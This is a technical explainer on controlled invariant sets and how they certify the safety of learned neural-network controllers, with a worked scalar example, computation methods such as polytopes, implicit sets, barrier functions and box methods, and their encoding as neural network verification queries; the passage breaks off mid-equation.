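# Controlled invariant sets as safety constraints for learned controllers, and the false alarms they raise

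## What does a controlled invariant set say about a learned controller?

A controlled invariant set is a region of a system's states where, for every state in the region, some allowed control input keeps the next state in the region. Control theorists have studied these sets since the early 1970s, mainly for controllers that engineers derived by hand. More recently, researchers have used them with learned controllers. A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters come from training on data or simulated runs. It takes the measured state of a system, such as a car's position in its lane, and returns a control input, such as a steering angle.

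A network trained to score well can still, on rare occasions, fail disastrously. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, point out that optimising a reward on sampled runs gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller. A network may keep a car in the middle of the lane on every test road and still run off a long bend that no test road contained. Checking that the car is safe right now doesn't help much, because a car that hasn't hit an obstacle may already be going too fast to brake in time. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, make the general point that some states satisfy every constraint even though a later violation is already unavoidable.

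Some programs improve on testing by computing, step by step, a region that contains every state the controller and the system can reach together, and checking that it contains no unsafe states. They can do this only for a limited number of steps. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, attributes the limit to approximation errors that compound from step to step, which prevent guarantees without a time limit. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) adds that performance falls quickly as the time horizon grows. A proof that covers a hundred steps does not establish safety at the next one. Invariant sets avoid this problem by replacing the long horizon with a condition on a single step.

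### The terms, on a system with one number for its state

The *state* x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. The *input* u is what the controller chooses. The *disturbance* d is any influence that the controller does not choose, such as road curvature or wind. Time runs in steps, and a known function f gives the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t)).

The *disturbance set* D contains the disturbance values that the guarantee must cover. The *safe set* S contains the state-input pairs (x, u) that the specification allows. A learned controller is a function π that sets the input to u(t) = π(x(t)).

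A system with a single number for its state is enough to show almost everything that matters:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + d(t), with |u| ≤ 1, |d| ≤ 0.5 and |x| ≤ 8 as the safe states.

Without input or disturbance the state grows by 20 per cent a step, so the controller has to keep pushing it back towards zero. Its push is limited to twice the largest disturbance, while the growth is proportional to x, so beyond some point between 0 and 8 the controller can't offset both the growth and the largest disturbance.

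For a system without disturbances, a set C of safe states is *controlled invariant* if every state in it has an allowed input that keeps the next state in C. In symbols, for every x in C there is a u with (x, u) in S and f(x, u) in C. A *robust controlled invariant set* meets the same condition against the whole disturbance set:

for every x in C there is a u with (x, u) in S such that, for every d in D, f(x, u, d) is in C.

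The union of two robust controlled invariant sets is another one, since each state can keep using the input that worked before. So there is a largest, the union of them all, and it is the *maximal robust set*, C_max. The *admissible inputs* at a state x are the inputs that do the job there:

A(x, C) = {u : (x, u) in S, and f(x, u, d) in C for every d in D}.

In the scalar system, the interval |x| ≤ c is hardest to stay inside from its edge, x = c, when the disturbance is +0.5. The best input there is −1, which moves the state to 1.2c − 1 + 0.5. This must not exceed c, so 0.2c ≤ 0.5 and c ≤ 2.5. *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (Liu and Ozay, 2021) gives a closed form for systems of this shape. When the controller does not know the disturbance in advance, the formula reduces to the input limit minus the disturbance limit, divided by the growth factor minus one, which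 here is (1 − 0.5)/(1.2 − 1) = 2.5.

No state outside that interval can belong to a robust controlled invariant set. If the state starts at 2.5 + e and the disturbance stays at +0.5, even the strongest opposing input leaves the next state at 2.5 + 1.2e. The excess therefore grows by at least 20% every step, whatever the input. This growth can take many steps to cause a violation. From x = 2.6, under the strongest opposing input, the state first passes 8 at step 22, so an exact analysis over 21 steps would find no violation.

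To keep the next state within ±2.5 under any allowed disturbance, the controller must keep the part it influences within ±2. So u is admissible when |1.2x + u| ≤ 2 and |u| ≤ 1.

| State x | Admissible inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 (every allowed input) |
| 1 | −1 to 0.8 |
| 2 | −1 to −0.4 |
| 2.5 | −1 only |
| 2.6 | none |

Every allowed input is admissible up to |x| of about 0.83, so the set does not restrict the network near the centre. At the edge, only one input is admissible. Smaller intervals |x| ≤ c, with c between 0.5 and 2.5, are also robust controlled invariant sets, but they leave the controller fewer choices. With |x| ≤ 1, for example, the admissible inputs at x = 1 run only from −1 to −0.7. Liu and Ozay note that, in general, a larger set never has fewer admissible inputs at a state that both sets share. The maximal robust set is therefore the natural benchmark, and it matters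 how close a computation can get to it.

The order of the quantifiers matters in the robust condition, which requires that for every state there is an input that works for every disturbance. The controller must therefore choose u before d is known. If the last two quantifiers are swapped, so that for every disturbance there is an input, the controller can choose u after d is known, and the condition is much easier to meet. The interval |x| ≤ 0.3 meets the swapped condition, because the input −1.2x − d cancels both the state term and the disturbance and never exceeds 0.86 in size. It fails the robust condition, because the disturbance alone spreads the next state over an interval of width 1 and the set is only 0.6 wide.

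*Exploiting Structure in Safety Control* (Liu, 2024) gives an even smaller example, with four states, two of them safe. At one safe state, s0, the first input keeps the system safe under the first disturbance, and the second input keeps it safe under the second. Neither input keeps it safe under both, so the maximal robust set contains only the other safe state, s1.

### From one step to every later step

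Suppose a learned controller π returns an admissible input at every state of a robust controlled invariant set C, and the system starts in C. The first input is admissible, so the specification holds at time 0 and the next state lies in C, whichever disturbance in D occurs. The same argument applies at each later state, so the system stays in C and the specification holds at every time step.

No error accumulates from step to step, because the argument shows only that the state stays in C and doesn't require computing where it will be after a thousand steps. The guarantee holds for any pattern of disturbances inside D, including one that reacts to the state in the most harmful way. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) proves a version for neural network controllers without disturbances: if the network's outputs over a set respect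 the input limits, and one step from anywhere in the set lands back inside it, then all constraints hold at all later times. Kresse and colleagues use the same idea in their definition of certified safety. They certify a controller for H steps if the computed reachable states miss the unsafe set for H steps. For an infinite horizon, they also require that the computed region at some step contain the region at the next.

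For the maximal robust set the implication also runs backwards. Liu states both halves:

- A safe controller exists for a starting state exactly when that state is in C_max.
- A given controller is safe from every state in C_max exactly when its output is admissible at every state in C_max.

An inadmissible output at some state either violates the specification immediately or lets some disturbance push the system out of C_max, where no controller can guarantee safety against every disturbance in D. With a smaller controlled invariant set, admissible outputs still guarantee safety, but an inadmissible output is not necessarily dangerous, because the state may leave the smaller set and remain in C_max.

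The guarantee holds only if the system starts in C, the function f describes it correctly, the controller knows the state, and the disturbance stays in D. It also covers only the moments at which the controller acts. Because a physical system keeps moving between those moments, Kresse and colleagues also bound the states it visits between controller updates.

### What some controller can do, and what this one does

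Whether a set C is controlled invariant depends on the system and its limits, not on any learned controller, because the condition requires only that a suitable input exists. A *forward invariant set* is defined for a particular controller π, so the input is fixed as π(x), and the condition requires f(x, π(x), d) to be in C for every x in C and every d in D.

If a set is forward invariant under the network, and the state and the network's output respect the specification on it, then the set is also robust controlled invariant, because the network's own outputs serve as the required inputs. The converse is false, even for controllers that look reasonable. Suppose a network trained on the scalar system computes u = −0.2x, clipped at ±1. This correction exactly cancels the growth, so if the disturbance alternates between +0.5 and −0.5, a run that starts at 0 stays between 0 and 0.5. Under a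 constant disturbance of +0.5, the state climbs by half a unit a step until the input reaches its limit, then faster, and passes 8 at step 15. Tests with alternating disturbances would not reveal this, but checking the one-step condition does so immediately, because the network's output is not admissible for |x| between 2 and 2.5.

A different network might compute u = −0.5x for |x| ≤ 2 but, because of a gap in its training data, return 0 beyond that. At x = 2.2 its output is inadmissible, and a run of bad disturbances from there drives the state out of the safe set. But from any state with |x| ≤ 2, the next state has magnitude at most 1.9, so the interval |x| ≤ 2 is forward invariant, and a system that starts there never reaches the states where the network returns 0. Whether this network is safe depends on where the system starts, so a verdict on a learned controller is incomplete without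 the starting states.

One could skip the general set and look directly for a forward invariant set of the network. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, do this for a regulator who must decide whether to certify a vendor's finished controller. If the set contains no unsafe state, every run that starts in it is safe for all time. Finding such a set is hard because a network makes the combined system strongly nonlinear and the set can have almost any shape. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) also notes that it is unclear how to adapt the tools for finite-time safety to this search. An earlier method trained the controller and the set together, so it can't be used when the controller is already fixed. Song and colleagues instead train a second, invertible network to reshape the state space so that a simple box can serve as the set, and they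 found a proven set for all 45 of their test systems.

A forward invariant set is specific to one network and may no longer be invariant after retraining. A robust controlled invariant set depends only on the dynamics, the limits and the disturbance set, so an engineer can compute it once and use it as a safety constraint on every later version of the network, either offline with a neural network verifier or while the controller runs.

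### Where the idea comes from

Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, looked for feedback controllers that guarantee, over a finite time interval, that the state lies in a specified region despite disturbances. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, extended the problem to an infinite time interval. The paper defines R(X) as the set of states in X at which some input keeps the next state in X under every disturbance, and calls X "strongly reachable" when R(X) = X. A strongly reachable set is the same as a robust controlled invariant set, and the largest strongly reachable subset of X is the maximal robust set.

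Two things in the 1972 paper bear directly on learned controllers. Its uncertainty model needs no probabilities, only the set of values that the disturbance can take. And its solution is a whole collection of control laws rather than a single optimal one, which is what leaves a trained network free to choose among admissible inputs for reasons of comfort or speed. Bertsekas also showed that finite and infinite horizons can truly come apart. There are systems with starting states from which, for any number of steps one names, some control law keeps the state in the region for that long, while no law keeps it there for ever. (Suitable compactness conditions rule this out, and the scalar system above meets them.)

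Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory from the mid-1970s, drawing on problems in biology and economics. Its central object, the viability kernel, is closely related to a controlled invariant set. It is the set of starting states from which at least one evolution satisfies the constraints for ever. Liu regards viability theory as essentially another representation of robust controlled invariant sets. By the end of the 1990s the control literature was large enough for a survey, Blanchini (1999), *Set invariance in control*. Blanchini and Miani (2008), in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*, recall that progress was delayed because the computers of the time could not run the early methods, so researchers abandoned them until the machines improved.

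### What a worst-case guarantee rejects

Blanchini and Miani call a criterion conservative when it implies a property without being equivalent to it. By that definition, the maximal robust set is not conservative as a criterion for safety against every disturbance in D, but it can be very conservative if only the disturbances that actually occur matter.

At x = 2 the scalar system needs an input of −0.4 or lower. If the network returns 0, the output is inadmissible, because a disturbance of +0.5 would carry the state to 2.9, outside the set. But if the disturbance is +0.1 or less, the state stays in the set, and an admissible output at the next step will keep it there. Even from 2.9, the disturbance would need at least another fifteen steps to push the state past 8 if the controller applied the strongest correction from then on. The set also excludes starting states that may be safe. From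 x = 3, for example, a controller can keep the state safe forever if the disturbance never exceeds 0.4.

A better algorithm would not remove these rejections, because 2.5 is the exact value under the definition. They come from the requirement that the condition hold for every d in D, which is also what lets a one-step check guarantee safety at all later times. Widening D for caution causes more rejections. With disturbances up to 0.8, the maximal robust set of the scalar system shrinks to |x| ≤ 1. With disturbances up to 0.9, it is empty, so every starting state and every controller output counts as unsafe, including the many that would have done no harm.

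## How are these sets computed?

Most methods for computing these sets repeat one operation. Given a target set X, the *predecessor operator* returns every state from which some allowed input puts the next state in X under every allowed disturbance:

Pre(X) is the set of states x for which some input u, with (x, u) in S, puts the next state f(x, u, d) in X for every disturbance d in D.

A set C is robust controlled invariant exactly when C lies inside Pre(C). For the maximal robust set the two are equal, so it is a fixed point of the operator, and one can search for it by applying Pre until the set stops changing. (Bertsekas's R(X) is the part of Pre(X) that lies in X.)

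In the scalar system with target set |x| ≤ c, the disturbance can move the state by up to 0.5, so the controller must bring 1.2x + u within c − 0.5 of zero. The input can reduce |1.2x| by at most 1, so the predecessor set is |x| ≤ (c + 0.5)/1.2, cut off at the safety limit of 8.

### Shrinking from outside and growing from inside

The *outside-in* iteration starts from all safe states. After k rounds, it has found the states from which a controller can guarantee safety for k steps. The *inside-out* iteration starts from a small set already known to be robust controlled invariant, such as |x| ≤ 0.5. Both use the same operator, and their bounds on |x| approach 2.5 from opposite sides.

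| Round | Half-width, outside-in | Half-width, inside-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7.08 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 6.32 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 5.68 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 3.39 | 2.18 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 2.45 |

The distance to 2.5 shrinks by a factor of 1.2 each round but never reaches zero, so in practice someone has to stop the computation, and it matters a great deal whether they stop above or below 2.5.

Suppose the outside-in iteration stops at round 10, where the set is |x| ≤ 3.39. From the edge of that set, the strongest input and the worst disturbance lead to 3.57, the edge of the round-9 set. When |x| is between 3.24 and 3.39, no input keeps the next state inside the round-10 set under the worst disturbance. The argument from one step to every later step therefore fails, and the set guarantees only ten safe steps. Running more rounds reduces this defect but doesn't remove it. The round-30 set, |x|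 ≤ 2.52, still has it on a smaller scale.

The inside-out sets are all invariant, so every row in the last column of the table is a valid set for a guarantee. If C is invariant, it lies inside Pre(C). A controller that can reach C can then also reach Pre(C), so Pre(C) lies inside Pre(Pre(C)) and is invariant too. Each round therefore produces an invariant set at least as large as the previous one. Running both iterations also bounds the error from stopping early. After 20 rounds, the true half-width must lie between 2.45 and 2.64.

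Growing a set from a seed can also fail because the seed doesn't grow. Take the system x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + d(t) with |u| ≤ 0.5, |d| ≤ 1 and the safe interval |x| ≤ 8. The whole safe interval is invariant. The seed |x| ≤ 1 is invariant too, but its predecessor set is again |x| ≤ 1, so the iteration never gets past it. Starting from |x| ≤ 1.1, the iteration fills the safe interval in seven rounds. For linear systems with convex, bounded constraints, Liu proved that if some later set contains the seed in its interior, the sets converge to the maximal robust set, and the largest distance between the current set and the maximal one shrinks at least exponentially. A linear program can check this condition while the iteration runs. In Liu's test with two states and one input, the check succeeded after two rounds and the iteration reached the maximal set after sixteen.

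### Polytopes and the cost of projection

With more than one state, the computer needs a way to store the sets. For linear systems the usual choice is a *polytope*, a region with flat faces, stored as a list of linear inequalities Hx ≤ h. If the system is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Ed(t) and the target, the safe set and the disturbance set are all polytopes, one application of Pre takes four operations:

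1. Tighten the target. From the right-hand side of each inequality, subtract the most that any disturbance can add to the left-hand side.
2. Take the preimage. Put Ax + Bu in place of the next state, which turns the tightened inequalities into inequalities on the pair (x, u).
3. Intersect with the safe set by adding its own inequalities on (x, u).
4. Project out the input, keeping each x for which at least one u satisfies the whole list.

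For the scalar system and the target |x| ≤ 8, tightening gives 7.5, so the preimage is |1.2x + u| ≤ 7.5. The intersection adds |u| ≤ 1 and |x| ≤ 8. The projection then combines two upper bounds on u, 7.5 − 1.2x and 1, with two lower bounds, −7.5 − 1.2x and −1. A suitable u exists when every lower bound is at most every upper bound. Two of these four comparisons are always true, and the other two give |x| ≤ 8.5/1.2 ≈ 7.08.

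The first three operations take little computation. Projection takes much more because, as in the scalar case, it pairs every lower bound with every upper bound. With 100 of each, removing a single input variable produces 10,000 inequalities. Most are redundant, but finding out which ones takes further computation, and the remaining inequalities carry over to the next input variable and the next round. The number of faces can also grow quickly with the number of state variables.

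Liu timed the standard computation on chains of integrators, in which each state accumulates the value of the next. It took 0.7 seconds for two states and 11 seconds for four, and had not finished after an hour for six. For a truck with trailers, it took 14 seconds with five states and had not finished after an hour with seven. Liu estimates that, in general, discrete-time methods could barely handle more than five states.

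One way to keep the computation quick is to allow only simple shapes, such as ellipsoids or polytopes with few faces, but these fit the maximal set badly. In Liu's tests without disturbances, an ellipsoidal method found a set with 46% of the maximal set's volume when the system had two states, and under 4% when it had six.

### Describing a set through future inputs

An *implicit* invariant set avoids the repeated projections by keeping extra variables. It is a set of pairs (x, v), where v describes a plan of future inputs, and the states x that appear in at least one pair form a robust controlled invariant set. Liu, with Tzanis Anevlavis, Necmiye Ozay and Paulo Tabuada, found a way to write such sets down directly, without iteration.

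The scalar system shows how. Choose the input as u = −1.2x + v, so that the state term cancels and x(t+1) = v(t) + d(t). Now let v have the same value for ever. At the first step the input limit requires |v − 1.2x| ≤ 1. From then on the state is v + d, with d the latest disturbance, and the input is −0.2v − 1.2d, which respects the limit for every disturbance exactly when |v| ≤ 2. The implicit set is therefore

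{(x, v) : |v − 1.2x| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 2}.

A suitable v exists exactly when |x| ≤ 2.5. Four linear inequalities thus describe the whole maximal set, which the iterations only approached.

With more states the construction is the same, but the plan is longer. Any controllable linear system (one whose inputs can steer the state anywhere, given enough steps and no limits) has a feedback that completely removes the effect of an old state after a fixed number of steps, ν. The plan consists of τ free inputs followed by a cycle of λ inputs that repeats forever. Because old states drop out and the inputs repeat, the constraints repeat as well, so meeting those of the first ν + τ + λ steps ensures that all later ones are met. The plan is used only to compute the set, and a controller can then choose any admissible input, periodic or not.

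Checking whether a state x belongs to the set means solving a linear program to find a suitable v. At x = 2, any v from 1.4 to 2 works, while x = 2.6 would need a v of at least 2.12, which is not allowed. Describing the set by inequalities on x alone still requires projection, but only once.

The table gives Liu's results for random safe sets as percentages of the maximal volume, with inputs limited to ±0.5 and disturbances to ±0.1. The last column gives the results of an earlier method that restricts the polytope to a simple form.

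| States | Implicit, τ = 0, λ = 2 | Implicit, τ = 4, λ = 2 | Simple polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 32.0 |
| 3 | 98.2 | 99.96 | 16.4 |
| 4 | 99.0 | 99.9 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 91.2 | 97.9 | 0 (a single point) |

The comparison ends at six states because no maximal set was available for larger systems. Liu computed the implicit sets within three seconds for systems with 200 states and no disturbance, and within five seconds for systems with 20 states and disturbances, where the tightening step takes most of the time.

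Without disturbances, these sets provably approach the maximal set exponentially fast as τ grows, provided that the interior of the safe set contains a resting point (a state and an input that leave the state unchanged). Convergence can fail without such a point. In Liu's two-state example, the only resting point is at a corner of the safe set, and the method returns just that point although the maximal set is a whole region. With disturbances, the sets converge to a limit that may be smaller than the maximal set. In a four-state test, the implicit set had 99.9% of the maximal volume for disturbances up to 0.05, 91.8% at 0.25 and 10.5% at 0.30. At 0.35 it was empty, although the maximal set was not. A supervisor that relied on the computed set at 0.30 would reject nearly nine-tenths of the states in the maximal set, in addition to those the worst-case requirement already excludes.

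This collapse happens because the plan is fixed in advance and can't respond to disturbances. *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Liu, Anevlavis and colleagues, 2021) replaces the fixed plan with a small finite-state machine, which reads each disturbance and looks up the next input in a table. The table entries are the free variables v. In one version, the machine stores the last L disturbances and has a separate input for every combination. The computation needs to consider only the corners of the disturbance set, because a convex set that is invariant for the corner values is also invariant for all the values between them. This version assumes that the controller measures the disturbance before it acts. For controllers that can't, the paper adds a one-step delay to the model, so that the machine's response to one disturbance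 becomes the input at the next step.

In Liu's four-state model of a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the fixed plan gave an empty set for a road-curvature bound of 0.03. The finite-state machine gave a set whose volume matched that of the maximal set to within sampling error, without measuring the curvature in advance. Computing this set took 0.07 seconds, compared with 15.5 seconds for the maximal set. However, the table of inputs grows quickly. For a chain of ten integrators, the description had about 360,000 inequalities in 24 dimensions and took over five minutes to write down.

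Actuator delays also raise the dimension, because the inputs already sent become part of the state. With m inputs and a delay of τ steps, the state gains mτ dimensions. Liu showed how to avoid most of the extra computation for linear systems. The method predicts the state τ steps ahead from the present state and the inputs already sent, then computes the maximal set for this prediction, which has only as many dimensions as the original state. Added inequalities keep the states in between safe. In the scalar system, the prediction error makes the effective disturbance 0.6 for a one-step delay and 0.72 for a two-step delay, so the predicted state must stay within ±2 and ±1.4 respectively. With a three-step delay, no robust set remains. Preview of coming disturbances enlarges the state in the same way, but no equally general shortcut exists for that case.

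### Nonlinear systems

Nonlinear dynamics bend flat faces, so the predecessor of a polytope is usually not a polytope. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* represents the set by a function instead. Let m(x) be the safety margin of a state, for instance 8 − |x|, which is negative when the state is unsafe. Start with V₀ = m and update

V(x) ← the smaller of m(x) and max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)).

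After k rounds, V(x) is the smallest margin that the best controller can guarantee over k steps against the worst disturbance. The states where V(x) ≥ 0 are exactly the outside-in set of round k, so this is the same iteration, except that it also gives each state a number. In continuous time, the update becomes the partial differential equation that the method is named after.

This approach works for almost any dynamics and any shape of set, and it is designed to compute the maximal set rather than a part that is easier to compute. However, it scales poorly with the number of state variables. Solvers usually store V on a grid, and with 100 values per variable, a full grid has 100 million points for four variables and a trillion for six. In 2024, Liu put the limit of the best methods of this kind at about ten state variables. Because a grid has gaps between its points, the computed boundary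 is also approximate and may lie slightly outside the true one. A guarantee therefore requires bounding that error or checking the result separately.

With *barrier functions*, the designer checks a proposed set instead of computing the largest one. The designer chooses a function h, takes the states with h(x) ≥ 0 as the candidate set, and proves that from each of them some input keeps h ≥ 0 at the next step under every disturbance. Many versions also limit how fast h may fall, which makes the controller brake gradually instead of at the last moment. The method needs no grid, so it can handle larger systems, but the designer has to find a suitable h, and a poor choice gives a small set or none at all.

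When the dynamics are polynomial, *sum-of-squares programming* automates the search. It looks for the coefficients of a polynomial h together with an algebraic certificate for the condition. For the scalar system, take h(x) = 6.25 − x², which is non-negative exactly when |x| ≤ 2.5, and the controller u = −0.4x, which stays within ±1 on that interval. The next state is 0.8x + d, and

6.25 − (0.8x + d)² = 0.8(6.25 − x²) + 5(0.25 − d²) + (0.4x − 2d)².

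The first term on the right is non-negative for every state in the set, the second is non-negative for every allowed disturbance, and the third is always non-negative because it is a square. So the left-hand side, which is h at the next state, is also non-negative. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying it out, without trusting the program that found it.

The search is an optimisation over a matrix whose size depends on the number of states and the degree of the polynomials. For a certificate of degree eight, the matrix has 210 rows with six states and 10,626 with twenty. When the program must find the controller as well as h, the unknowns in one are multiplied by the unknowns in the other. Solvers then usually hold one fixed while they improve the other, which may not lead to the largest set. A failed search is inconclusive, since a certificate of higher degree might still exist.

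### When the plant model is a neural network

So far, f has been a formula that an engineer wrote down. For some systems, the best available model is itself a neural network, trained on recorded behaviour to predict the next state from the current state and input. Such a network can have many thousands of parameters and no convenient algebraic form. Two recent methods for this case use the outside-in iteration but store the set as a collection of boxes.

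*Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for networks with ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. The method fills the safe set with boxes and tests each one. A box passes if a single control input sends every state in it into the current collection of boxes. Li, Wei and colleagues chose boxes partly because barrier-type methods require the user to fix the form of the function beforehand.

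The test has two stages. The program first uses interval arithmetic to bound where the network can send the box under any allowed input. If that region lies entirely outside the collection, the box fails. Otherwise, an optimiser searches for a suitable input, with the network written as linear constraints plus yes-or-no variables. Three of these variables for each unit record whether its input is negative throughout the box, positive throughout, or changes sign. Others ensure that the predicted region avoids every hole in the collection. When no input works, the program cuts the box in two and tests the halves, and it discards a box that still fails at the smallest permitted size. After each full pass, the program tests the remaining boxes against the smaller collection, and it stops when a pass removes nothing.

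Unlike the polytope version, this iteration must end, because there are only finitely many boxes to remove. The final set passes its own test, whereas a set obtained by stopping early from outside does not. In the scalar system, if the test also covers the disturbance and the boxes are 0.4 wide, each half-width rounds down to a multiple of 0.4. The sequence runs 8, 6.8, 6, 5.2, 4.4, 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8, 2.4 and stays at 2.4. Rounding inwards reduces the half-width by 0.1 and gives an invariant set. Li and colleagues prove that their method always returns either an empty set or a controlled invariant set, and that the number of passes is at most one more than the number of smallest boxes in the safe set. The method also finds an input that works for each remaining box, which provides a simple backup controller.

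The optimisation is the slow part, because its yes-or-no variables can make the problem very hard to solve as the network grows. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) avoids this optimisation. Its model adds a neural network's correction to a known formula, and the network may use smooth units as well as ReLU.

For each box, the method computes an upper and a lower bound on every component of the next state, both linear in the input. The bounds for the formula come from a Taylor expansion with a bounded remainder, and those for the network come from a relaxation technique that neural network verifiers also use. Together the bounds form a predicted box that moves as the input changes. Whether this box fits inside the collection can change only when one of its sides crosses a boundary line of some box in the collection.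 The inputs at which a given side meets a given boundary line form a line or plane in the input space. These lines or planes divide the space into finitely many pieces, and the answer is the same throughout each piece, so testing one input per piece is enough.

In the scalar system, with the disturbance included, the states from 2.0 to 2.4 go to between 1.9 + u and 3.38 + u. This predicted interval fits inside ±2.4 exactly when u ≤ −0.98. Its ends cross other box boundaries as u varies, but whether it fits changes only at −0.98, so one test at u = −0.99 is enough for the whole piece from −1 to −0.98.

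Ye and colleagues also run a second iteration that finds states certain to lie outside the maximal set. A box joins this excluded region if, for every allowed input, the predicted region leaves the safe set or falls into what the iteration has already excluded. This divides the safe states into an invariant set, an excluded region and an undecided remainder. They prove that the first two are classified correctly and that the iterations end. They also show that if some input can send a state strictly inside the current collection, the state passes once its box is small enough, so finer boxes reduce the loss from using one input for a whole box.

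The method was tested on a lane-keeping model used earlier by Li and colleagues. A car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide drives at 6 metres per second in a lane 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 0.75 metres on either side. The model has two states, the sideways displacement and a combination of displacement and heading that roughly gives the displacement one car length ahead. Its only input is the steering angle. The plant network, which models the car's motion, has hidden layers of eight and four units and was trained on 200,000 samples. With 1,024 divisions along each axis, computing the invariant set on a desktop computer with a graphics card took 3.8 seconds for steering limits of ±5 degrees and 0.9 seconds for ±10 degrees.

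A second test also had two states, with two inputs and a much larger network (three hidden layers of 256 units) that modelled a turbulent flow carrying a small vehicle. The computation took 80 seconds at 1,024 divisions per axis and 34 minutes at 4,096. In both tests, the undecided region shrank with finer boxes. Ye and colleagues show this in plots but don't give areas, and they leave measuring the approximation error to future work, so the fraction of safely controllable states that the method misses is not yet known.

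In both methods, the number of boxes grows with the number of states. At 1,024 divisions per axis, two states give about a million smallest boxes and four states give about a trillion. Large boxes that pass early save much of this work, and a graphics card can test many boxes at once, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case grows exponentially with the number of states.

### What still needs checking

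Several of these methods produce sets that are proven invariant for the model. Theorems guarantee this for the implicit sets and for every set the two box methods return. Growing a set from a proven seed keeps the proof valid at every round, and a sum-of-squares identity is itself a proof. Because the programs round numbers, a careful user leaves a small margin or repeats the final check in exact arithmetic.

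Researchers also train networks to act as barrier functions or to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value V, because a network needs no grid and can handle many state variables. Training enforces the invariance condition only at sampled states, so the learned set may not be invariant. Suppose training on the scalar system produced the candidate set |x| ≤ 2.6. The condition fails only for |x| above 2.583, which is about 0.6% of the set. A hundred random test states would all miss that strip about half the time, yet from the strip a persistent disturbance drives the state past 8. The learned set is a useful guess, but it can serve as a safety constraint only after a verifier has checked the condition over the whole region.

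When the plant model is a learned network, the proof applies to that network, and the real vehicle may behave differently. In the lane-keeping test, the mean squared prediction error was about 5 × 10⁻⁷. If that is in the state's own units, the typical error is 0.7 millimetres, or half the width of the smallest boxes. But this is an average, and a guarantee needs a bound on the largest error. With such a bound, one could treat the error as a disturbance and compute a robust set. Neither Li and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues include disturbances, and Ye and colleagues leave the robust case to future work. Leaving out disturbances can make a set too large. For the scalar system, the maximal set is |x| ≤ 5 without disturbances, but a model error of up to 0.05 reduces it to |x| ≤ 4.75.

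## How does the set become a test of a neural network's inputs and outputs?

The safety guarantee requires a learned controller to return an admissible control input at every state of the invariant set C. Checking a single state takes one pass through the network. A neural network verifier checks infinitely many states at once. The user gives it a region of network inputs (here, states) and a requirement on the outputs, and it tries either to prove that the requirement holds throughout the region or to find a point that violates it.

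### From a polytope to a list of queries

Take a linear plant, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Ed(t), and a polytope C with the inequalities Hx ≤ h. Each row Hᵢ describes one face of the polytope. The next state is on the right side of face i if

HᵢAx + HᵢBu + HᵢEd ≤ hᵢ.

The controller must choose u without knowing d, so the same tightening as in the predecessor computation removes the disturbance: subtract from hᵢ the largest value, wᵢ, that HᵢEd can take. With the network's output in place of u, this gives

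HᵢAx + HᵢBπ(x) ≤ hᵢ − wᵢ.

The full property is that, for every x with Hx ≤ h, this tightened inequality holds for every face and π(x) stays within the input limits.

Verifiers work by looking for a violation, so the property has to be negated. "Every state" becomes "some state", and "every face" becomes "at least one face":

there is an x with Hx ≤ h and, for some i, HᵢAx + HᵢBπ(x) > hᵢ − wᵢ.

Each face gives one query, and each input limit gives one more. If no query has a solution, the network passes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard file format, VNN-LIB, that follows the same convention: a specification describes the counterexamples, and the property holds if none exist. The format also accepts "or", so a user can put all the faces into one file.

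The inequality contains both x and π(x), while the format requires conditions on the network's outputs alone. The usual remedy is to extend the network with a connection that carries x unchanged to the end and a final linear layer that computes HᵢAx + HᵢBπ(x). One of the competition's benchmarks, a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, uses this extension.

Tightening is valid only if the controller does not receive d as an input. If it does, its output changes with d, so nobody can compute the worst case beforehand. The query must then keep d as a variable limited to D, and the verifier searches over x and d together.

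In the scalar system, the maximal robust set is |x| ≤ 2.5 and the disturbance can shift the next state by at most 0.5. The set's two faces therefore give two queries: whether any x in the set has 1.2x + π(x) > 2, and whether any has 1.2x + π(x) < −2.

Let *controller A* be a network that returns −0.3x, clipped to between −1 and 1. On |x| ≤ 2.5 the value −0.3x is at most 0.75 in size, so the clipping has no effect, and the next state before the disturbance is 0.9x. At x = 2.3 this is 2.07, which is more than 2, so x = 2.3 is a counterexample. Controller A returns −0.69 there, but an admissible input would be −0.76 or lower. A disturbance of +0.5 would take the state to 2.57, outside the set. Every state in the set with |x| above 2.22 is also a counterexample, and these states make up about 11% of the set. A counterexample proves that the output is inadmissible at that state, but whether the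 system would become unsafe in use also depends on where it starts and which disturbances occur.

### How a verifier finds the answer

Most verifiers handle networks of ReLU units, which return the larger of zero and their input. Controller A is a small network of this kind, since

π(x) = −1 + ReLU(1 − 0.3x) − ReLU(−0.3x − 1).

One approach is to encode the network exactly. Suppose a unit computes y = ReLU(z), and z lies between known bounds l < 0 and m > 0. Add a variable b that can only be 0 or 1, and require

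y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ mb, y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

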